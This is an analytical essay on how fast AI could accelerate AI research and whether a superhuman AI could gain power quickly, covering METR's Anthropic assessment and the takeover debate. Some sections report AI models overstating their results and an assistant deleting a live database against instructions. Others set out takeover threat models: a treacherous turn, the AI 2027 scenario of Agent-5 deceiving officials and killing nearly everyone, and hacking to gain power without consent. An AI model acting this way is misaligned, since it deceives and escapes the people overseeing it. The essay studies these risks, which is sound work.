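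Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had trouble finding a near-term event on which they disagreed. They eventually gave probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence, since both had thought a gold medal unlikely.

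AI's effect on AI research is a more direct test. If takeoff is continuous, research should speed up noticeably well before AI can do all of it, and companies can measure this before the wider economy changes. Sarma and colleagues call this effect the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest rethinking any plan that assumes slow progress once AI does more than half of AI research.

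## How much is AI speeding up AI research so far?

By autumn 2026, AI was probably making AI research much faster at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. Google DeepMind, a close competitor, reported no significant speed-up. Neither result shows whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because that requires progress to keep getting faster after the initial speed-up.

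### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

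The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index borrows a statistical method from exam marking, described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In the form that Epoch AI uses, a model with capability C should get a share

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

of a benchmark's questions right, where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests. To look for acceleration, researchers fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

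METR found that Anthropic's benchmark progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

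The unreleased models are important to this result. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The public models alone would leave that possibility open, as he explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

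METR guessed, without decisive evidence, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first gains in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier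 labs* proposed that the public be able to see how developers allocate computing power.

Anthropic and METR both have interests in the result. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story. Rapid progress appeals to investors, but it also strengthens the case for restricting the company, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and free use of their models. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future for criticising the redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this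 person's work.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

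Anthropic's public statements moved towards the same conclusion over three months. Its August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

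Acting on a forecast makes sense for a safety policy, since waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But the announcement adds little to METR's measurements as evidence of acceleration. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to mention any risk that investors might later accuse it of hiding.

### Catching up, or speeding up?

Anthropic's acceleration might have a more ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on the public Epoch index also started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through problems. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that change, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement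 doubled once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

METR's figures are compatible with this explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 also fits nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why it has continued, and METR's reasons on that point are mostly redacted.

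Industry-wide growth can also mislead, because it can speed up even if no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic at about tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, came to make up a larger share of the total.

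Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score on the public index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at that rate. Epoch AI described the new score in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend. One high score cannot establish a new rate, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled it about a week later. Even if AI is accelerating Anthropic's research more than its rivals', no widening lead is visible yet in the public models.

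Data on pretraining, the first stage of training, could help to separate the explanations. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's loss over time in November, and Anthropic's chief science officer did the same in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Both companies' losses fell over time. If AI were speeding up research of every kind, Anthropic's loss should have started to fall faster too. If the capability index started rising faster while the loss kept to its old trend, the gains more likely came from reinforcement learning, though AI might have helped with that as well.

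### From more code to faster progress

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

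Automating 80% of the work would not make research 80 times, or even eight times, as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI reduces 80 of them to nothing. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the project is only five times as fast. If AI instead did that work ten times as fast, the project would take 8 + 20 = 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the whole becomes

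1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because engineers now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

The same formula is a reason not to take much comfort from a small speed-up. Automating 80% of the work allows a gain of at most fivefold, while automating 90% allows up to tenfold and 99% up to a hundredfold. Most of the acceleration could therefore come when AI takes over the last few tasks that still need people.

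In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code implies for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that each line was still worth as much as before. Under a standard economic formula, their output would then rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even free and instant coding would only double researchers' output, and they would need only twice as much code. Some of the extra code must therefore be replacing other kinds of work or be worth less than the old code. A commenter suggested that it was worth less, having found that AI made it cheaper to test product ideas but did not turn up good ones any more often.

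Staff surveys give higher numbers, but they are weak evidence. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and judges that very unlikely. In METR's survey of AI use (2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing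 answer as a "no".

Cotra explains why even a modest acceleration in overall progress would require researchers to work much faster. If half of progress normally comes from better software and half from more computing power, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If software progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, as Davidson and Houlden assume, tripling it requires researchers to work nine times (3²) as fast. The table applies the same assumptions to the other estimates.

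| Estimate | Speed of researchers' work | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, from code written in spring 2026 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic staff poll, March 2026 | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Needed for overall progress to double | 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| Highest figure in informal staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

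The spring figures are too low to account for a doubling of progress. Either AI became far more useful to Anthropic's researchers between spring and autumn, or something else caused part of the acceleration, or progress did not double. The October polls support the first possibility, but METR gave them little weight because staff had answered without much thought. Cotra estimates that a doubling now requires about a tenfold gain, since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her estimate depends on METR's result, so it is not independent evidence for it.

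### Tests of AI as a researcher

Experiments that give AI a research problem avoid the difficulty of interpreting code counts and surveys. In these experiments, AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the exact multiple depends on how inefficient the program was originally, so the result does not mean that Claude can make real training runs 52 times as fast.

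In a longer project, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

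Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports much worse results. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew about the human method.

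The results differ partly because the AIs were compared with different human work. Anthropic compared its agents with what two people managed in a week. Epoch compared its models with a human success that was good enough to become a test, and most human attempts to invent a training method would also fall short of it. But such successes are what move the field forward, so Epoch's test is closer to what an AI would need to do to replace leading researchers. Epoch also had less to gain from a good score than Anthropic, which was testing its own product.

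*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents without an automatic score, on two research questions whose human-written answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a question they have already answered. The study does show that an AI can complete every step of a project without producing a finding that experts accept, a failure that counting code written or experiments run would not reveal.

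Research taste is the more difficult skill, and it is central to the speed of takeoff in the AI Futures Project's latest model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested it on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each AI model or human expert designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them, so programming skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. The AI models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests that the best model at that time was only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

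This is the strongest evidence that AI might overcome the shortage of computing power for experiments. An AI that can learn the same thing from experiments with less than half the computing power has, in effect, more than doubled the supply. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, that would make research about 1.5 times as fast, even with no increase in labour. But someone had already chosen the eight questions, and much of a senior researcher's value comes from choosing which questions to study.

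Evidence from real work at Anthropic is more mixed. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, five months earlier, was 51%. However, Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first set is useful for showing improvement from one model to the next, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude has better judgement than the people it works with.

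### Google DeepMind's contrary result

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed that to more computing power and investment.

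People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If AI did the other 12% instantly and had no effect on the rest, programming would be only 1/0.88, or about 1.14, times as fast. The real gain is probably larger, since AI can speed up a change without making it alone. But a company could have AI write most of its code and still find no clear acceleration in its models.

The result is compatible with METR's, because the two companies use different models, organise their research differently and measure progress with different internal indexes. Anthropic's acceleration also includes any catching up it did in reinforcement learning. But DeepMind's experience is evidence against the idea that heavy use of AI coding tools is enough by itself to double the rate of progress.

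Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression soon afterwards in an interview, where he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Newer models may have changed the situation within weeks, or he may have been using the term loosely for any help that AI gives. Both the interview and the October report come from a company that wants regulators to see it as careful and customers to see it as fast, but the report deserves more weight because it is backed by measurements and the interview is not.

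### From a faster pace to an explosion

The doubling in the pace of progress that METR found resembles the initial jump that Davidson and Houlden expect when AI takes over research work, and it has come while people still do much of that work. But two straight lines with different slopes cannot show whether the pace will keep rising, as an intelligence explosion requires. Anthropic may have moved to a new steady pace or may be starting to accelerate continuously.

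Cotra takes the second possibility seriously. If AI lets researchers work ten times as fast now, and better models soon make them even faster, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation assumes that the acceleration will compound, which is the point in dispute.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what METR's result implies for each of three steps in the feedback loop. Better models seem to add far more research labour than he had expected. Extra labour also seems to speed up research even when training compute grows no faster than before. This is evidence against the view that computing power is already a strict limit, but not against the milder view that a shortage of it will cap the acceleration at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis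 of several specific ones.

The last step is from research effort to better models. Davidson points out that if sceptics are right that AI did not cause the faster progress, and hiring and computing power for experiments did not speed up either, then the same effort must have produced more progress than before. That would also strengthen the feedback loop once AI does take over the research. Progress from catching up with a method that OpenAI already had would be an exception, since a company can do that only once. Davidson thinks the evidence overall makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

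A further acceleration will be harder to detect than the first. Models now get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so those tests can no longer show much improvement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

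## Would a superhuman AI gain power over the world quickly?

A superhuman AI would probably gain power slowly if it had to rely on ordinary customers, companies and regulators. By late 2026, AI had greatly increased the amount of code programmers wrote, but it had increased the amount of finished software much less and had no clear effect on national productivity. An AI could gain power faster if it did not need anyone's permission, for example by breaking into computers, or if governments gave it authority because they feared a rival country.

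### Two places to stop a takeover

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps: AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and powerful systems then act against human interests. People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can block the first step, because a capable enough system would find some route to power. They therefore focus on alignment, which would make even a powerful system safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is best to intervene at the first step, by limiting what AI systems can control while letting their capabilities grow.

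An AI that could run a country's electricity grid better than any engineer would still have no power over the grid until the operators connected it or it broke in. The operators may take years to trust it, while a break-in might take hours. So how quickly an AI first gains power depends heavily on whether it needs people's consent.

### A lead big enough to dominate the world

Bostrom argues that one AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources that would let it dominate the world completely. Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, explains that a fast takeoff makes this more likely because it can turn a short head start into a large gap in capability. If two projects follow the same path L months apart, and capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as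 the other. A three-month lead makes the leader about 19% more capable if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

In the historical cases Bostrom considered, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead. His argument therefore holds only if takeoff is very fast or the lead is unusually long. It also depends on rivals being unable to catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work.

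Christiano gave an opposing view in the same notes. Inventors usually sell or lease a new technology because it is worth more when more people use it, and the rest of the world then improves it faster than the inventors could alone. He calculated that a team with a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, it would produce the equivalent of $10 trillion, a modest share of world output. A company with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to produce as much.

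A commenter objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole world if it can overpower the main armies or steal what others make. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that war also requires expensive equipment. He thought governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company was to steal from the rest of the world.

Another participant pointed to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Critics answered that those conquests depended heavily on European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. His reply is a good reason not to picture a takeover as robots against humans, but it makes the AI's success depend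 on people who could refuse to help.

Grace added that AI systems could together be far more capable than humanity without any of them having a decisive strategic advantage, because different people and companies might control different copies. Control is usually divided this way when a technology spreads. Bostrom's argument therefore requires the copies to act as one, or a single project to control them all.

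In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the AI hides its intentions until it can win. MIRI also expects the AI to prepare in secret, and so disputes the assumption that governments would have time to respond once the system is in use (*What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence). But waiting is a good strategy only for an AI without rivals. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that if several AIs could each take over eventually, each has a reason to strike before the others, even with poor odds. Even a failed attempt might kill hundreds of millions of people.

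Sotala therefore defines a lesser "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. An AI might gain this advantage with only one or two dangerous skills, such as hacking or designing pathogens, even if it were mediocre at everything else. How much skill it needs depends on the defences it faces.

### How the AI takes over in *AI 2027*

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* is the best-known detailed account of how an AI might use its capabilities to gain power. It follows Agent-5, a misaligned AI that a fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts using internally in November 2027. The table shows what happens next and the assumption that matters most at each step.

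| When | What happens | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day and increasingly rely on its advice | Its developers cannot show that its goals differ from theirs |
| 2028 | The US armed forces give it a large role and take people out of some decisions | Officials fear China more than they fear the AI |
| 2028 | Agent-5 runs special economic zones that make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Governments waive the usual rules, and better planning replaces years of trial and error in factories |
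| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs agree to a joint successor that secretly serves them both | Rival AIs can make deals that people cannot check |
| 2030 | The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Robots can already run the economy without people |

The first step is the most plausible, partly because it does not require superhuman persuasion. AI 2027 claims it would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials already want to beat China, and Agent-5 gives them useful advice on how. So this step could still happen even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will never far surpass trained humans at persuasion.

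The most important transfer of power also happens long before the robots arrive. According to the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 has no army then, and officials could still switch it off, but they no longer want to. So even if factories were built slowly, people would still lose control unless the officials changed their minds.

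The robot factories are the most speculative part. The authors compare them to the factories that switched from making cars to making tanks and planes in the Second World War. They add that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might double in less than a year too. But a car factory does not make its own presses, computer chips or steel, so its output of cars is weak evidence about how fast it could build another factory.

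A doubling time of one year would also be too slow for the scenario, which has robots and factories filling large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Starting from a million robots a month at the end of 2028, the factories would make about 32 million robots by the middle of 2030, or roughly one for every 250 people. The authors expect faster doublings, since the zones can trade with the ordinary economy and some insects and plants double in weeks, but no industry has come close to that speed.

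### Why technologies usually take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gain influence in four stages. In the July 2026 talk on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan illustrated the stages with software engineering.

1. Methods: researchers build more capable language models.
2. Products: companies turn the models into coding agents, which programmers can use in their work.
3. Early adoption: programmers try the agents and learn which ways of working produce dependable software.
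4. Adaptation: companies, jobs and laws change to make full use of the technology.

He thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software. It might eventually give each team its own custom programs, so that the world needs far fewer software companies. A sudden breakthrough in methods would speed up the first stage but would not replace the other three.

Their main example is factory electrification. A single steam engine used to drive every machine in a factory through belts and gears, and owners gained little when they first replaced it with an electric motor. The large gains came only when they arranged machines in the order of the work and changed how they trained and hired people. Narayanan concludes that AI agents will not be "drop-in replacements" for workers either.

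In medicine, the delay comes from testing treatments on people. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Even if an AI could design a cancer drug in an afternoon, it would still take years to find out whether the drug helps patients live longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think organisations make AI systems earn important roles. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible and it ignores traffic laws, the owner will shut it down, and it will never get to run a paperclip factory, let alone the world. Driverless cars have mostly followed this pattern. Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks than Waymo, and both lost their place in the market.

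Waymo has to keep showing that its cars are safe, even with a strong safety record. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). California still barred them from freeways on 11 November, after several entered a construction closure.

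This filter works best against incompetent AIs. Agent-5 would pass it easily, because it does excellent work until it no longer needs people's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can address with tests, inspection of a model's internals and several layers of defence. Slow adoption would therefore protect people from a deceptive AI only if those methods work, or if adoption is slow enough for people to discover the deception by accident.

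### Could an AI get round the delays?

In its reply to the essay, the AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had found that hospitals and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without hospital approval. A chatbot requires no new building and hardly any training, so people can adopt it without waiting for their institutions.

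The two sides are partly measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. This answer is right about influence but less convincing about economic output, which depends on what people do with their other working hours.

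The AI Futures Project mainly argues that only three adopters matter much for its scenario: the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. Their superintelligence could then help remove other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. The project concedes that factories and robots face higher barriers, but doesn't think these are insurmountable.

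An AI seeking power could also ignore many of the delays that limit AI's benefits. Clinical trials slow down new medicines because companies need approval to sell them, but a criminal can use a weapon without anyone's approval. Physical testing would still cause some delay, since a pathogen or drone that works in a simulation may fail in the real world.

The two sides also disagree about learning from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that driverless cars took more than two decades because each round of learning had to wait for safe road tests. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so future AI could learn much faster than today's. But proving that a system drives well takes longer than teaching it to. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a new system has to drive about 300 million miles without a death before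 anyone can be 95% confident that it is no worse. Better learning does not shorten that test, although regulators could decide to accept weaker evidence.

Sotala lists reasons why people might free an AI voluntarily, including profit, pressure from rivals and misplaced confidence that it is safe. An AI might also gain control while officially only giving advice. If a company's AI adviser had never been wrong, few managers would risk their jobs by overruling it.

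Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have long raced to cut corners on safety, and that in steamboats, mining and meatpacking this continued until regulation made companies bear the cost of accidents. They expect less of a race between countries because a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly harms itself. For the same reason, countries had an arms race in nuclear weapons but did not race to build nuclear power.

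The comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* works well for hospitals and banks. But the paper explicitly excludes military AI, and *AI 2027* relies on a military race to get its AI into weapons and factories. Evidence that civilian companies adopt AI cautiously is therefore a poor guide to what a frightened government would do. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis by Second Thoughts, concludes that the normal technology view depends on a prediction that AI will not quickly become general and capable enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and on people choosing not to abandon caution. A military race would put more pressure on that choice than on the prediction.

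### How reliable are AI agents?

If unreliability keeps AI out of important roles, it matters whether more capable systems are also more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The models were released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

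The study separates reliability from accuracy, the average share of tasks a system gets right. Suppose two agents each have 70% accuracy. One always succeeds at seven tasks out of ten and always fails at the other three, so a company can safely give it the seven. The other has a 70% chance of success at every task, so any task might go wrong. For each task, the researchers' measure of consistency is

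(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. The first agent scores 1 on every task. The second scores (1.4 − 1)², or 0.16, and has only a 17% chance of doing the same task correctly five times in a row.

The twelve measures also cover how well agents handle technical faults and reworded instructions, whether they detect their own failures, and how much damage their mistakes do. Narayanan said in his talk that overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points while accuracy rose dramatically. The models handled technical faults well, but they often did worse when instructions were reworded without changing the meaning. Recent models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall chances of success more accurately. They improved little at consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

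These results support the normal technology view, but they do not show that reliability will stay low. A system that succeeds 99% of the time at every task scores 0.96 for consistency, so a system that is accurate enough will also be consistent. The study also used only two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each, and it predates the strongest models of late 2026.

The study's own examples also weaken the claim that AI systems must be shown to be reliable before people give them consequential work. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. People had given both systems such work before they were reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to learn from mistakes that are small enough to correct, as these were, so their argument depends on early mistakes staying that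 small.

Unreliability would also hinder an AI that was plotting against people. A secret plan with 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, works only 36% of the time if any step's failure exposes it. The same AI would have much better odds at a task where it could retry after each failure.

### From more code to a richer economy

Programmers adopted AI early, so their work is a good place to look for its effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against the idea that AI merely produces more bad code, though a proposed change is only an early step toward a product that customers use.

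Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Narayanan's account of software work offers an explanation. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes a third of the work 2.8 times as fast, which is what a 180% increase means, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of

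1 / (2/3 + (1/3)/2.8) ≈ 1.27,

or 27%. The close match with 30% is partly luck, since his "third" is a rough guess and 180% is the top of a range. But it shows that the two findings fit together without any mystery. Even free and instant coding would make the whole job only 50% faster until AI could do the other two-thirds as well.

National figures show even less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. At 2.1% a year, output per hour takes about 33 years to double. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US output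 by about 0.3%, but that gain comes from spending on AI, whether or not AI makes anyone more productive.

These figures fit the four stages well, but they would also fit the early part of *AI 2027*, in which most economic change comes after AI has automated AI research. They are stronger evidence against the view that today's systems would transform the economy as soon as people had access to them. They also do not measure political influence, through which Agent-5 gains most of its early power.

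### Attacks that need no customers

Hacking is the clearest example of how a capable AI could gain power without being widely adopted. The victims have already connected their machines to the internet, and an attacker does not need their consent. The attacker also does not need to be reliable. A tool with a 1% chance of breaking into any one network has a 95% chance of breaking into at least one of 300, if the attempts are independent.

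In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can help attackers but think defences can keep up. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails to obtain passwords. AI could scan an employee's social media profiles and write a convincing message, and the model would lack the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training could still stop the attack, because they do not depend on who or what wrote the email.

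Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. But every organisation that uses faulty software remains vulnerable until it installs the repair, and some take a long time to do so. Slow adoption therefore helps the attacker here, although it protects people from an AI that needs their consent to gain power.

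The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary defences would stop a superintelligence. It compares a hostile one to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. A good password keeps out ordinary criminals, but a determined spy agency can tamper with the victim's phone or recruit an employee. The comparison depends on the AI being far more capable than the defenders and whatever AI they use, and is much weaker if its lead is small.

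An AI may not have to break into computer systems if people have already given it access. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the security principle of "least privilege", which gives each person or program only the access it needs for its task. In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain instead puts Agent-4, the misaligned system that later designs Agent-5, in charge of the company's cybersecurity, because Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker and OpenBrain fears Chinese spies.

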